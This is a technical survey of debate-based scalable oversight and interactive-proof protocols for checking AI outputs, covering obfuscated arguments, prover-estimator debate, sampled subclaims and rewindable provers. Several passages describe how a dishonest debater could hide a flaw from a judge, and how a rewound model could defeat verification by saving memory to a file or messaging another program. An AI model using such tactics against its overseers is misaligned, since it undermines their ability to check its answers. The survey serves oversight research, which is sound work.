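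This contrast is why AISI's alignment team counts an interactive-proof result as relevant to AI safety only if it relativizes. Relative to a randomly chosen oracle, single-prover proofs fall short of PSPACE with probability 1, so they fail for more than the oracles theorists built to defeat them. Debate meets the team's requirement, but the proofs of Feige and Kilian and of Condon and colleagues do not, because both use techniques that fail when the judge queries an oracle.

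The rule is a reasonable default, but "must" is too strong, and the team itself presents it as a heuristic. Some tasks need no human judgement. For instance, a program whose code is available can check a formal mathematical proof. Human judgement is also a particular oracle that is far from random, because people tend to answer similar questions in similar ways. A theorem that fails for most oracles might still hold for this one. Chen and colleagues looked for single-prover proofs that still work with an oracle, partly because debate assumes, perhaps unrealistically, that two models are equally able and that one of them is truthful.

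Another way around the rule uses a model trained to predict the judge's verdicts, which Irving and colleagues suggest as a way to save human time. That model is a program, so a single prover could in principle apply the algebraic methods to it. This would prove which verdict the model would output, which is useful only to the extent that the model predicts the human judge correctly.

A protocol that relativizes can still give bad answers, because a theorem that holds for every oracle also holds for a biased one. In online comments, Irving describes debate as a fast way to evaluate a large computation that one could also carry out in full by following every branch. If human judgements are systematically wrong, the full computation may be unsafe, and a perfect debate would only reach the same result sooner. UK AISI's *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* therefore lists good human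 input among debate's requirements, along with a solution to obfuscated arguments and guarantees about exploration during training.

### Other oversight schemes and their classes

Irving has matched other proposals for scalable oversight with complexity classes in the same way, always assuming a polynomial-time judge and optimal play.

| Scheme | How it works | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Debate with n moves | Two debaters argue before a judge | Level n of the polynomial hierarchy |
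| Debate with polynomially many moves | The same, with longer debates for longer questions | PSPACE |
| Amplification | A person splits a question into parts, a model answers them, and the person combines the answers | PSPACE |
| Cross-examination | Debaters can also question copies of each other that do not remember earlier questions | NEXP |
| Market making | One model predicts what the judge will finally believe, and another offers arguments that change the prediction | R, all problems that some algorithm can solve, given enough time |

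Irving and colleagues arrived at debate while trying to understand amplification. Amplification requires a person to think of useful subquestions, whereas in debate the opponent finds the weak point. Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano proposed adding cross-examination, which lets debate decide problems in NEXP because it makes a debater commit to an object too large to write down. Suppose Alice claims that an exponentially long formula has a satisfying assignment. Bob questions copies of Alice until he finds a clause that her values violate. The judge then asks separate copies of Alice for the few values in that clause. Since no copy knows what the others were asked, Alice cannot adjust her answers to satisfy the clause. This argument relativizes, unlike the proof that MIP = NEXP.

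Market making reaches R only if the players can use pointers, which are short references to texts too long for the judge to read. Irving doubts that R is the right class for it once the model includes practical obstacles, though he has not formalised the doubt. He sees a higher class as a sign that, other things being equal, a scheme might help unreliable human judges more. That advantage may never appear in practice, because the classes describe optimal players, which training may not produce.

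### The 2018 experiment

Language models in 2018 were too weak to debate in words, so Irving and colleagues used images of handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. The judge was a neural network trained to recognise a digit from a few randomly chosen bright pixels. It was right 59.4 per cent of the time with six pixels and 48.2 per cent with four. Two debaters saw the whole image. One claimed the correct digit and the other a false one, and they took turns revealing one bright pixel each until the judge had six, or four. The judge then chose whichever claim it rated higher. The debaters could not lie about a pixel, but they could choose misleading ones.

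The experimenters let the liar try each of the nine false digits, averaged the results over repeated games, and counted the image as a win for the liar if any of the digits succeeded. Even so, the honest debater won on 88.9 per cent of images with six pixels and 85.2 per cent with four. These figures fell to 74.4 and 59.7 per cent when the liar did not have to name a digit in advance and won if the judge made any mistake. Most successful lies passed a digit off as an 8 or a 9, probably because the honest debater could reveal only bright pixels and so could not show that part of an 8 was missing.

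These results suggest that honesty has an advantage in this game when both sides play well. They do not show that training would produce honest debaters, because the experimenters decided who would lie and trained neither side. Both debaters chose pixels with a search that tried 10,000 continuations per move and had full access to the judge's network. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) reports that Kovařík later used debate to train an image classifier.

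Irving and colleagues also built a website where two people argued over whether a hidden photograph showed a cat or a dog, and each could reveal one pixel to a human judge. They found it extremely hard to lie successfully in informal games, but they ran no formal experiment.

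## Debate between provers with limited computing power

The theorem that debate decides exactly PSPACE assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, which trained models do not have. One model might take a second to produce a lie that its opponent would need a century to refute.

### Doubly-efficient debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore limit how much work an honest debater must do. In doubly-efficient debate, some procedure answers the question in T steps, some of which call on human judgement, again modelled as an oracle. The honest debater must be able to win in little more than T steps, even against a liar with unlimited computing power, and the judge must do far less work. The debaters predict what people would say, as models trained on human writing can, but they may misreport their predictions. Only the judge consults real people, so only the judge's questions count as human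 effort.

In the protocol, Alice writes out a log of the whole computation, including her predictions of the human answers. Bob names one entry that he thinks is wrong. The judge reads that entry and whatever it directly depends on, asks a person at most one question, and rules for Alice if the entry is correct and for Bob otherwise. Alice wins when she is honest, because every entry is correct. If she lies about the outcome, at least one entry must be wrong, and Bob can find it by running the procedure himself.

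Suppose a buyer wants to know whether a contract with 3,000 clauses could cost her more than £5 million. The procedure is to ask a lawyer how much each clause could cost and add up the answers. Alice says the total is £4.2 million. Her log has 3,000 entries, each with a clause, the definitions it relies on, the figure she expects from the lawyer and the running total. Bob's total is £6.1 million. They differ only on clause 1,340, where Alice wrote £100,000 and Bob expects the lawyer to say £2 million. The lawyer reads that clause with its definitions and gives a figure. Bob needed Alice's log to win, because no single clause could cost more than £5 million. If the contract were ten times as long, the debaters would do ten times the work, but the lawyer would still read one clause.

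The judge has no time to read the whole log, so this protocol uses cross-examination to get the disputed entry from a separate copy of Alice. With language models, this only requires running the same model again with the earlier messages removed. Without cross-examination, the debaters can use the halving method from the PSPACE proof, but the judge then has to read whole memory states.

The table gives the resources required, up to constant factors. S is the amount of memory the procedure uses, l is the length of a question to a person, and K measures how sensitive the procedure is to small errors.

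| Setting | Honest debater's time | Judge's time | Human judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed human answers, no cross-examination | T log T | S log T | constant |
| Fixed human answers, cross-examination | T log T | l log T | constant |
| Varying human answers, cross-examination | K²T log T | K² + l log T | K² |

### When people disagree

People often answer the same question differently, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues also treat a human answer as coming from a person picked at random. Alice now writes down the probability of a "yes" at each step. For example, she might claim that 75 per cent of raters would call a certain study flawed. If Bob disputes this, the judge polls raters and checks whether the share is close to 75 per cent.

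If Bob doesn't dispute Alice's claim that the answer is "yes" with probability 0.75, the two debaters draw the answer together. Each names a number between 0 and 1 without seeing the other's, and they add the numbers and drop any whole part. If Alice says 0.7 and Bob says 0.6, the result is 0.3, which is below 0.75, so the log continues with "yes". The result is random as long as either debater chooses at random, so neither can steer it. This also prevents a lie that was possible in the original debate game, where a debater could report heads on every toss of a simulated coin.

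A poll gives only an estimate, so Alice can misstate every probability slightly without getting caught, and these misstatements could add up over many steps. The theorem therefore requires the procedure to be K-Lipschitz, meaning that changing the probability of every human answer by at most ε changes the probability of a final "yes" by at most K times ε. If the procedure asks one random member of a group of 1,000, K is about 1, because small errors in the answers cause equally small errors in the result. If it instead asks all 1,000 people and reports whether the number of "yes" answers is odd, a 0.1 per cent chance of error in each answer makes the result wrong 43 per cent of the time. Brown-Cohen and colleagues doubt that asking for such a statistic is even meaningful when the answers are uncertain.

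Every T-step procedure satisfies the condition with K proportional to T, but the protocol saves human effort only if K grows more slowly than the square root of T. The number of questions can also be constant in the theorem's sense and still be far too large to ask. With K = 1, the published proof has the judge collect 192 × 150² × ln 100 answers, or about 20 million, to settle a single dispute. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use different constants in a version they checked by computer.

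### Arguments too long to write out

T counts steps that a person could judge. Alice may choose the steps herself. For example, if she is asked whether caffeine helps students learn, she can write a plan for reviewing the studies, justify it and carry it out, and Bob can then dispute any step. But she has to write out the whole argument, and *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a 2024 post about this work, acknowledges that a human-readable argument may be far too long to write out. A model may answer quickly using a heuristic it learned in training, even though a justification that people could follow would be as long as the training data.

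The natural remedy is recursion. Suppose Alice reaches her answer in 1,000 steps, and justifying any one of them to a person would take another 1,000. A full log would have a million entries. If she writes only the 1,000 top-level steps and then expands the one that Bob disputes, she writes 2,000. The saving grows quickly with more levels. However, Bob can no longer check each entry by recomputing it, because Alice may choose steps that neither debater knows how to verify. He may be sure that her conclusion is false but not know which step to dispute.

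### Obfuscated arguments

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano described debates in which people argued about physics problems in front of judges who knew less physics. They found that a dishonest debater could often construct an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate, even for an opponent who knew that the conclusion was wrong. They called this the obfuscated argument problem.

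Alice can use formal logic to defend a claim X that both debaters know is false. She picks a statement B that neither can settle and that is about as likely to be true as false. She then splits X into two claims, "B implies X" and "if B implies X, then X is true", which together imply X. If B is true, the first claim is false and the second is true. If B is false, the reverse holds. So exactly one of the two claims is false, but Bob would have to settle B to know which.

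Alice can split each of the two claims again in the same way, using a fresh statement each time. A true claim splits into two true ones, and a false claim into one true and one false. After ten rounds of splitting there are 1,024 claims, of which exactly one is false. Bob knows that one of them is false, but as far as he can tell, each is equally likely to be the false one. If he picks a half at random in every round, the debate reaches the false claim one time in 1,024, and Alice wins otherwise. A judge who checked claims at random instead would need to check 973 of them for a 95 per cent chance of finding the false one, and a judge with time to do that would have little need for a debate.

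The judge can't side with Bob whenever he says that there must be an error somewhere, because true arguments would then lose. An honest argument may also have 1,024 steps that all have to hold, and a dishonest Bob can claim that one of them is wrong. In both debates the judge sees a long argument, one debater who trusts it, one who doesn't, and a step that is correct when checked. The judge can't always side with Alice either, because false arguments would then win.

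In some number theory problems, both debaters can be certain that an argument contains an error. If p is an odd prime, dividing 2ᵖ⁻¹ by p leaves remainder 1. Dividing 2²²⁰ by 221 leaves remainder 16, so 221 is not prime, though the calculation does not reveal a factor. Suppose Alice claims that 221 is prime because it has no factor from 2 to 5, none from 6 to 10 and none from 11 to 14, just below its square root. Only the claim about 11 to 14 is false, since 221 = 13 × 17. Bob can find 13 by trial and error, but he could not find a factor of RSA-2048, which has 617 digits, this way. A similar test quickly shows that RSA-2048 is composite, but if Bob could always tell which of Alice's ranges contained a factor, he could factor the number.

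Discrete logarithms are another example. The powers of 3, divided by 17, leave every remainder from 1 to 16, so some exponent from 1 to 16 must give a remainder of 12. Alice can deny this by claiming that no exponent from 1 to 8 gives 12 and that none from 9 to 16 does. The exponent 13 gives 12, so her second claim is false. If the prime had several hundred digits instead of two, Bob could still be sure that the exponent existed, but he would know of no efficient way to tell which half contained it.

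Barnes and Christiano do not expect the factoring trick to work in a real debate, because an honest debater could explain to the judge that finding factors is much harder than checking a primality test. They worried more about the physics arguments, because the dishonest ones looked no different from the honest ones. Two honest arguments had about 30 claims each when less than half of each argument was written out, and judges often had to be at least 99 per cent sure of a claim to favour the honest side. They conclude that if the debaters run in polynomial time, the judge can trust only conclusions in MA, a version of NP in which the checker may toss coins. These are roughly the conclusions that a debater could justify by writing out the whole argument. They make an exception for arguments robust enough to be wrong only if they contain many flaws, because random checks would easily find one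 of them.

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* describes one attempt to save recursion, in which Bob tests Alice. He multiplies two primes and asks a fresh copy of Alice about the factors of the product. If she claims that a range contains no factor when he knows it does, he has caught her in a false claim. A reader asked why Alice couldn't just answer that she doesn't know. The reply was that Bob would need to show that his problem and hers are equally hard, and that nobody knew how to do that. The test is also impossible for some hard problems. For example, if the problem is to find an input that a cryptographic hash function maps to one fixed value, nobody can feasibly create an instance with a known solution.

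### Prover-estimator debate

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) no longer require Bob to find the error. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, only has to estimate how likely they are to be true, separately and in combination. Alice then picks a subclaim whose probability she thinks Bob got wrong, and splits it in the next round. After a fixed number of rounds, a person judges the single remaining claim.

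Payoffs depend on whether Bob's estimates are consistent with one another. In each round, Alice says whether his estimate for the current claim is too low, too high or about right. A trusted source of randomness then draws truth values for the subclaims from Bob's probabilities, and the current claim scores 1 if those values would make it true and 0 otherwise. If Alice said "too low", she receives that score minus Bob's estimate, multiplied by the round's stake. If she said "too high", she receives the negative of that amount, and if she said "about right", she receives nothing. In the last round, the human verdict replaces the random draw. Bob loses whatever Alice gains. The stakes grow by a factor ρ each round and reach 1 in the last. Alice also receives a small opening payment if her answer to the original question matches a draw from Bob's first estimate.

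To see why Bob cannot profit by lying, suppose that eight of twelve trials found a drug effective and Alice claims that most did. Let ρ be 4, which makes the stakes 1/16, 1/4 and 1. Bob falsely puts the probability of her claim at 20 per cent. This cuts Alice's expected opening payment from 1/16 to 1/80 and saves Bob 0.05. Alice says that 20 per cent is too low and splits her claim into twelve, one for each trial. If Bob now gives honest estimates, every draw shows a majority, and Alice receives 1/4 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.2, which is more than Bob saved.

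Bob can avoid that loss only by choosing estimates under which the majority fails 80 per cent of the time. The majority fails only if at least two of the eight positive trials count as negative, so his estimates for those eight must be at least 20 percentage points too low on average. Alice picks an estimate that is at least that far off and says "too low". A person reads the trial and confirms that it was positive, and Alice receives at least 0.2 at the full stake. Bob has saved 0.05 and lost 0.2 either way.

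Now suppose Alice lies. She makes a false claim and repeatedly splits it in two, for ten rounds. Bob gives the original claim a probability of 0 and says that exactly one of its two halves is false, with each equally likely to be the false one. He doesn't treat the halves as independent, because then there would be a one in four chance that both are true, which would contradict his estimate of 0 for the whole claim. If he continues in this way, he gives the final claim, which Alice presents to the human judge, a probability of 1,023/1,024. If she says that this is too low, she gains 1/1,024 when the claim is true and loses 1,023/1,024 when it is false, so on average she gains nothing. She has also missed the opening payment because her first answer was false.

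Most obfuscated arguments are less regular than this. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that for any strategy Alice uses, there is a Bob whose estimates she can distinguish from the truth with at most a small advantage. They start with a Bob who considers every combination of answers equally likely. They then look for a test, built from Alice's strategy, that distinguishes his estimates from the truth, adjust the estimates to defeat that test, and repeat until no such test remains. The number of adjustments is limited, so the final Bob needs only a limited number of calls to Alice's strategy. The number of calls contains the factor 2³ᵠ, where q is the number of subclaims in a round. This factor is 512 for three subclaims, but about 69 billion for the twelve trials in the example.

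Nobody could carry out this construction, because each adjustment requires the true answers. The theorem guarantees that a good Bob exists, but training would still have to find him. Bob also has to respond to a strategy Alice has already settled on. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore recommend updating Bob several times in training for every update of Alice. They prove that if Bob then responds about as well as he can, Alice does best by answering almost all questions correctly. The guarantee is an average over a distribution of questions, so she may still be wrong on some.

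### Stability

The calculation with the drug trials worked because Bob could not discredit the conclusion without being badly wrong about some trial. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call a way of splitting a claim ρ-stable if errors of at most ε in the probability of each subclaim make the conclusion wrong with probability at most ρε. With eight positive trials out of twelve, ρ is 4. If a conclusion rests on three true pieces of evidence and any two would be enough, ρ is 1.5. If it rests on a chain of 1,000 steps that must all be correct, ρ is 1,000, because Bob can give each step only a 0.1 per cent chance of being wrong and still claim that the chain is certain to fail somewhere.

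A small ρ greatly reduces the number of debates needed for training. Suppose there are ten rounds with three subclaims each. If Bob picks subclaims at random in ordinary recursive debate, he may need about 3¹⁰, or 59,000, debates to catch one flaw. If ρ is 1.5, prover-estimator debate needs on the order of 1.5¹⁰, or 58, debates to produce a useful signal. If the argument is a chain in which every step matters, ρ is as large as the number of subclaims and this advantage disappears.

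The designers fix ρ in advance. If Alice's only arguments are less stable than ρ requires, a dishonest Bob can spread small doubts over her subclaims and win even though she is right, which is a failure of completeness. Soundness does not depend on stability, so Alice still gains nothing on average from a false claim, however she splits it. If a developer is wrong about stability, the system would therefore fail to establish some true answers, which is less dangerous than rewarding false ones. For a large piece of software, Alice might need enough overlapping tests that a doubt about any one of them hardly matters. For mathematical proofs, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest having a computer check the proof and leaving only the less formal claims to debate.

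In *Prover-Estimator Debate*, a post on the first version of the protocol, Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) state that a stable argument exists whenever enough independent pieces of evidence support the truth, but that a judge may find it hard to tell whether the evidence is independent. That version defined stability in terms of conditional probabilities, and its main theorem contained an error, which Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and corrected. The definition now uses the probability of each subclaim by itself.

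### Barnes's objection

Beth Barnes commented on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post that she was very impressed by the technical work but did not think it should greatly change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for recursive oversight. She also thought the words "avoiding obfuscation" in the paper's title were a bit misleading. The 2026 version keeps the title, but its abstract claims only to mitigate the problem.

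Jacob Pfau, who works with Irving on debate, asked her why. He suggested that she might have known all along that obfuscation threatens only completeness, though the result would still be new to most people who knew of the problem, or that she might think a proof that a small Bob exists is too weak to matter in practice. Barnes replied that she had always seen it as a completeness problem, and that a judge could already get soundness by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated. She and Christiano had wanted a way to tell honest arguments of that kind from dishonest ones, and she did not think the new protocol solved the examples in their original post.

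Barnes's objection is sound, and the corrected theorem does not answer it. An honest argument in which 1,024 steps must all hold still loses unless the designers set ρ so high that the debate saves nothing. The new results are a precise condition under which an honest argument wins and a proof that a dishonest one gains nothing even when that condition fails. Irving agreed with Barnes's comment, and he and Brown-Cohen had already written that they could not say whether most questions have stable arguments.

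Barnes saw two ways obfuscation might be manageable. The first is that it may be rare in practice, either because such arguments are hard to construct or because debaters can usually find a short and stable argument for what they know. She thought the honest debaters in her experiments might have done better with more independent lines of evidence. But she also cited Christiano's counterexample of a model that has learned to translate a language without any example translations. The second is that there may be a protocol that recognises when the debaters could find a flaw if there were one, as they could in the proof of a primality test.

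Another commenter asked what happens if Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob does not. Irving answered that in the theory, both debaters have the same heuristics, as if they were copies of one model or very similar. If Alice is a stronger or very different model, she may be able to steer the debate in ways Bob cannot defend against. Prover-estimator debate therefore offers no guarantee when a weaker model checks a stronger one.

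Barnes and Irving want more experiments. Irving thinks that most studies since 2020 have been too small or too shallow to detect obfuscation. Barnes would prefer to run fewer debates with well-trained judges, and to test whether the judges reach the right answer very reliably rather than whether debate beats a baseline by a statistically significant margin. Pfau proposed a test of how often stable arguments exist. Two debaters see a textbook proof that the judge cannot see, and argue over whether the book uses one theorem to prove another. A dishonest debater can offer a different proof that is also correct, so the honest one has to argue from what makes a proof natural. Pfau could not say what independent evidence of naturalness would look like.

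## Fewer questions to the judge, and proofs with a single prover

A debate takes human time and works only if one debater argues for the truth. Four papers from 2026 try to reduce that time or remove the need for a truthful debater.

### How much of a debate the judge must read

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) defines the debate query complexity of a yes-or-no question about n-bit inputs as the smallest number of bits a judge must read, from the input and the debaters' messages combined, for the honest debater to be able to win every time. The debaters have unlimited computing power and may write as much as they like.

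Suppose a circuit of a million logic gates computes the answer. Alice writes down the output of every gate, and Bob names one gate whose output doesn't follow from its inputs. Bob's message takes 20 bits, because 2²⁰ is just over a million. The judge reads those 20 bits and three more, Alice's values for that gate and its two inputs. The total is 23 bits, and in general it is the base-2 logarithm of the number of gates, plus 3.

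The judge's own work can be checked in the same way. At the end of any debate that a polynomial-time judge could decide, Alice writes out the judge's whole calculation, and Bob names the step he disputes. If the calculation has nᶜ steps, naming one takes c log n bits. Every problem in PSPACE therefore has a debate in which the judge reads O(log n) bits (at most a fixed multiple of log n).

The converse also holds, with one qualification. A judge who reads ℓ bits, choosing each based on the earlier ones, can look at fewer than 2^ℓ positions across all possible cases. If ℓ is c log n, this is less than nᶜ, so a table of polynomial size can list what the judge reads next in every case. The debaters can skip the rounds the judge would never look at. What remains is an ordinary debate of polynomial length, except that someone has to give the judge the table. The table depends only on n, but there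 may be no efficient way to compute it. Such a table is called advice, and PSPACE/poly is the class of problems solvable with polynomial memory and advice of polynomial length. Debates in which the judge reads O(log n) bits can therefore solve exactly the problems in PSPACE/poly.

The same counting gives a lower bound. If the answer can depend on any of the n input bits, the judge must be able to read any of them, so ℓ is at least log n, or 20 for an input of a million bits. A judge who tosses coins and may be wrong a third of the time saves at most three bits. Stronger lower bounds are probably hard to prove. Showing that some problem in NP needs log n + 6 bits would also show that it needs circuits of at least 8n gates, and the best proven lower bound for such a problem is about 5n.

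A million-bit input needs at least 20 queries, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues are too optimistic when they conclude that around 20 are enough however complex the problem. If the judge's calculation takes n³ steps, the judge reads 63 bits under their method. That is still very few, and most of them only tell the judge where to look. The theorem does not count human judgements separately, and it assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. The paper leaves both matters open.

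### Sampling the subclaims

Finding the faulty step is the hard part for debaters with limited computing power. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a protocol in which Bob does not have to find it. Alice splits her claim into subclaims and says which of them are true. If her conclusion depends too heavily on a few subclaims, Bob can show this and win at once. Otherwise he picks a subclaim at random, and they debate that one next. After a fixed number of rounds, a person judges the last claim.

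In the earlier example of twelve drug trials, Alice claims that most of them found the drug effective, and she lists eight. If her conclusion is false, at most six did, so at least two of her eight are wrong. Bob picks one of the eight at random and has at least a 1/4 chance of picking a wrong one. If she had listed only seven, the conclusion could be false with only one of them wrong, and his chance could be as low as 1/7.

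For other kinds of conclusion, Bob gives each subclaim a weight, chosen so that any set of errors that would overturn the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. The smallest possible total weight of all the subclaims is called the fractional block sensitivity, ρ. If Bob picks a subclaim with probability proportional to its weight, and there are enough errors to overturn the conclusion, he picks a wrong one with probability at least 1/ρ. In the tr ​ials example, ρ is 4 with eight positive trials, which each have weight 1/2, and 7 with seven, which each have weight 1. Li and colleagues show that this measure is equivalent to the stability that prover-estimator debate requires, so the two protocols handle the same problems.

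Over r rounds, Bob catches a false answer with probability at least 1/ρʳ. Suppose there are three rounds, each claim is split into twelve subclaims, and ρ is 4. Bob then catches Alice with probability at least 1/64 in one debate, and at least 95 per cent over 191 debates. Each debate ends in one human judgement, so this takes 191 judgements, compared with 1,728 to check every final claim.

The guarantee is stronger than the one for prover-estimator debate because it holds for each question, not only on average. Honesty is also each debater's best strategy whatever the other does, so Bob doesn't need to adapt his strategy to Alice's.

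Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol that treats human judgement as a black box can do much better on the same argument. If the final questions are all different, even a checker that sees the whole tree of subclaims must ask at least (1 − 2δ)ρʳ of them to be right with probability 1 − δ. In the example, 90 per cent reliability takes at least 52 questions. The protocol is called instance-optimal because it comes close to the minimum for every argument, not only for the hardest ones. The count includes questions that Bob answers himself by predicting what a person would say. Doubly-efficient debate would need only one real human judgement here, but Bob would have to work through all 1,728 claims.

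This bears on Barnes's objection to prover-estimator debate. An honest argument in which 1,024 steps must all hold has a ρ of 1,024, and the lower bound means that no black-box protocol can check it efficiently by recursion. Li and colleagues accept this, because they distrust any argument that relies on fuzzy human judgement at each step and fails if one judgement is wrong. That attitude is sensible for social science but less helpful for software, where one bad line can matter. They suggest that a better protocol might exploit the limits on Alice's computing power, or assume something more about human judgement.

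### What a single prover cannot do

All these protocols need an honest Bob whenever Alice lies. A proof with a single prover would remove that need, but Chen and colleagues cite a theorem by Annalisa Barbara, Alessandro Chiesa and Ziyi Guan showing that no such proof works for all computations with oracles.

To see why, suppose the task is to ask 1,000 questions and report whether the number of "yes" answers is odd. A dishonest prover can change one randomly chosen answer and do everything else correctly, which makes the reported result wrong. A verifier who checks 50 answers has only a 5 per cent chance of finding the false one, and has to check 950 for a 95 per cent chance. The computation is easy, so giving the prover more power would not help. Cryptography doesn't help either. Guan and colleagues note that efficient verification remains impossible even if it only has to stop cheaters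 with limited computing power.

### Spot-checking a robust computation

Chen and colleagues avoid the problem by restricting the computation. They call a computation ε-robust if changing at most a fraction ε of the oracle's answers never changes the output. If changing an early answer changes which questions come later, the later answers count as changed only if they are wrong for the new questions.

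Suppose a computation uses a million human judgements and is robust to 1 per cent of them being wrong. If the prover claims a false output, any list of answers that leads to it must contain more than 10,000 wrong ones. The verifier picks 300 answers from the list at random and asks people the corresponding questions. The chance that all 300 checks miss the wrong answers is below 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9 per cent, so the verifier catches the prover about 95 per cent of the time. 300 checks would still be enough for a billion judgements.

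The prover must fix its list before it learns which entries the verifier will check, and the verifier needs to know that the listed answers lead to the claimed output. One of the protocols by Chen and colleagues meets both requirements with a hash function, much as Kilian's construction does. The prover fixes the list by hashing it and also proves that this list gives the claimed output. The verifier does little work, but the soundness is only computational.

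Another of their protocols uses no cryptography. It relies on interactive proofs of proximity, in which the verifier reads a few entries of a long string and rejects if the string is far from every acceptable one. In this protocol the verifier gets those entries from the prover, who might change them to suit the questions. To prevent this, the prover sends checksums of its answers at the start and later proves that the entries match them. If some questions depend on earlier answers, the prover has to do this for one level of questions at a time. The protocol saves far more human effort than computing time, because part of the verifier's computing time is proportional to ε times the number of judgements times the depth of the circuit. With a million judgements and an ε of 1 per cent, that is 10,000 times the depth.

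### When the oracle is a polynomial

A third protocol by Chen and colleagues works for any computation but requires the oracle to be a low-degree polynomial. The verifier then needs only one oracle query. Suppose the oracle squares its input modulo 17, and the computation queries it at 3 and then 5. The correct answers are 9 and 8. The prover encodes the queries as G(X) = 2X + 1, which equals 3 at X = 1 and 5 at X = 2. It encodes the answers as F(X) = G(X)² = 4X² + 4X + 1. It commits to both polynomials and proves that the answers F(1) and F(2) lead to the claimed output.

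The verifier picks a random point, say 7, and the prover reveals that G(7) = 15 and F(7) = 4. The verifier asks the oracle about 15 and gets 4, which matches F(7). If the prover had falsely claimed that the oracle's answer for 5 was 9, it would have needed a different polynomial for F. As in sum-check, the false polynomial could match the true one at only a few points, here at most two of the 17. The real protocol uses far more points.

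Chen and colleagues suggest using this for a database such as the web, since any database can be extended to a low-degree polynomial. But the polynomial's value at a random point generally depends on every entry, so someone the verifier trusts has to go through the whole database to supply it. The protocol also assumes that the short integer solution problem has no efficient algorithm. It can't be used for human judgement, because people can't answer questions at the extra points.

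### Provers that the verifier can rewind

People who supervise an AI model often also run it, so they can save its state and restore it later. Guan and colleagues define a rewindable interactive proof as one in which the verifier may save and restore the prover's state at any time.

The prover first works out all the oracle's answers and the value of every gate, and encodes them so that an error anywhere affects many positions, but it sends none of this. The verifier saves the prover's state, asks for one position, restores the state and asks for another. If the verifier is checking that a gate's output follows from its two inputs, a prover that remembers what it said about the output and one input can choose the other input to fit. After a restore, the prover remembers neither reply and does not know which gate the verifier is checking, so it replies as if it had written everything down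 in advance. The separate copies of Alice in cross-examination serve the same purpose.

Restoring the state replaces the hash function, so the proof is sound even against a prover with unlimited computing power. The honest prover's work grows only in proportion to the size of the computation. The verifier has to read the circuit once, but after that its running time for each input depends on the lengths of the input and output and on 1/ε, not on the size of the circuit.

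Soundness fails if the prover has any memory that the verifier does not restore. A model that can write to a file could record each question, read the file after the restore, and adjust its replies as before. It could do the same by sending messages to another running program. The verifier therefore has to control every channel through which the model could preserve information across a restore. This seems feasible for a model that only produces text, but much harder for an agent with tools and a network connection.

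### The experiments

Guan and colleagues tested their protocol on the task from the 2018 debate experiment. The oracle was a network with the same design as that experiment's six-pixel judge. Each computation queried the oracle on many random six-pixel views of one image and determined whether most of the views favoured a given digit.

The number of views ranged from 2⁸ (256) to 2²⁶ (about 67 million). The verifier needed a median of about 76 oracle queries at every size, with at most a one in 2⁴⁰ chance of accepting a false result. It became faster than direct evaluation at about seven million views, and at 67 million it took an eighth of the time. The prover took about 60 times as long as direct evaluation at the largest sizes. These comparisons are unfavorable to the protocol because each query was only a table lookup. If each query required running a large model or asking a person, the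 verifier would save time on much smaller computations.

The protocol needed few queries because these computations were robust, with a median ε between 0.30 and 0.32. With an ε of 1 per cent, the same error bound would take about 2,800 queries. Guan and colleagues had also chosen the 50 images partly for robustness. They acknowledge that this task did not need a prover, since the verifier could have estimated each majority by sampling about as many views itself. The experiment does measure the resources the protocol uses.

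A second experiment compared rewinding with Flock, a state-of-the-art SNARG, on batches of an ordinary hash function with no oracle. Guan and colleagues took the proof system inside Flock and replaced its cryptographic commitments with rewinding. The prover ran 1.8 to 2.1 times faster because it had no hashing to do, could leave parts of its encoding unfinished until the verifier asked for them, and used a lower security level. The lower level was acceptable because a rewound prover gets one attempt, which the verifier sees, whereas someone forging a SNARG can keep trying in private until a forgery works. However, a rewindable proof convinces only the party that controls the machine, while anyone can check a SNARG.

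### The protocols compared

The table leaves out constant and logarithmic factors. Here n is the combined length of the input and output, J is the number of human judgements in the full computation, D is the depth of the circuit, and k is the number of levels of questions that depend on earlier answers.

| Protocol | Assumptions | Verifier's computing time | Human judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubly-efficient debate with cross-examination | One debater is honest and can find the faulty step | Length of one question | Constant |
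| Debate with sampled subclaims | One debater is honest; the argument's sensitivity is at most ρ | r short rounds per debate | One per debate, ρʳ debates |
| Robust computation, no cryptography | ε-robust | k(εJD + 1/ε + n) | k/ε |
| Robust computation, with hashing | ε-robust; the prover cannot break the hash function | 1/ε + n | 1/ε |
| Low-degree oracle | The oracle is a low-degree polynomial; a hardness assumption | n | One query, but not one a person could answer |
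| Rewindable proof | ε-robust; the prover has no outside memory | 1/ε + n, after reading the circuit once | 1/ε |

### Is human judgement robust enough?

Chen and colleagues think robustness is a natural assumption. People make mistakes, so an output that changes whenever a few of their answers change doesn't mean much. If a task is not robust, they suggest adding redundancy, for example by rephrasing a question or taking the majority answer from several people.

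Majority votes reduce random mistakes, but they do not make a computation more robust in the sense the theorems need. Suppose a contract is safe only if all of its 1,000 clauses are harmless. Changing one answer, or 0.1 per cent of the total, can reverse the conclusion. If five people judge each clause, a dishonest prover has to change three of the 5,000 answers, which is only 0.06 per cent, because it can choose to put all its lies on one clause. Redundancy helps if it adds separate lines of evidence for the conclusion, as in the trials, but not if it only repeats each question. Chen and colleagues leave open how to turn the idea of redundancy into a theorem.

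In the contract with 3,000 clauses, Alice's whole error lay in one clause. A lawyer checking clauses at random would have to read 2,850 of them to have a 95 per cent chance of finding it, compared with one in the debate. Many safety questions are similar, such as whether a large program contains a single malicious line.

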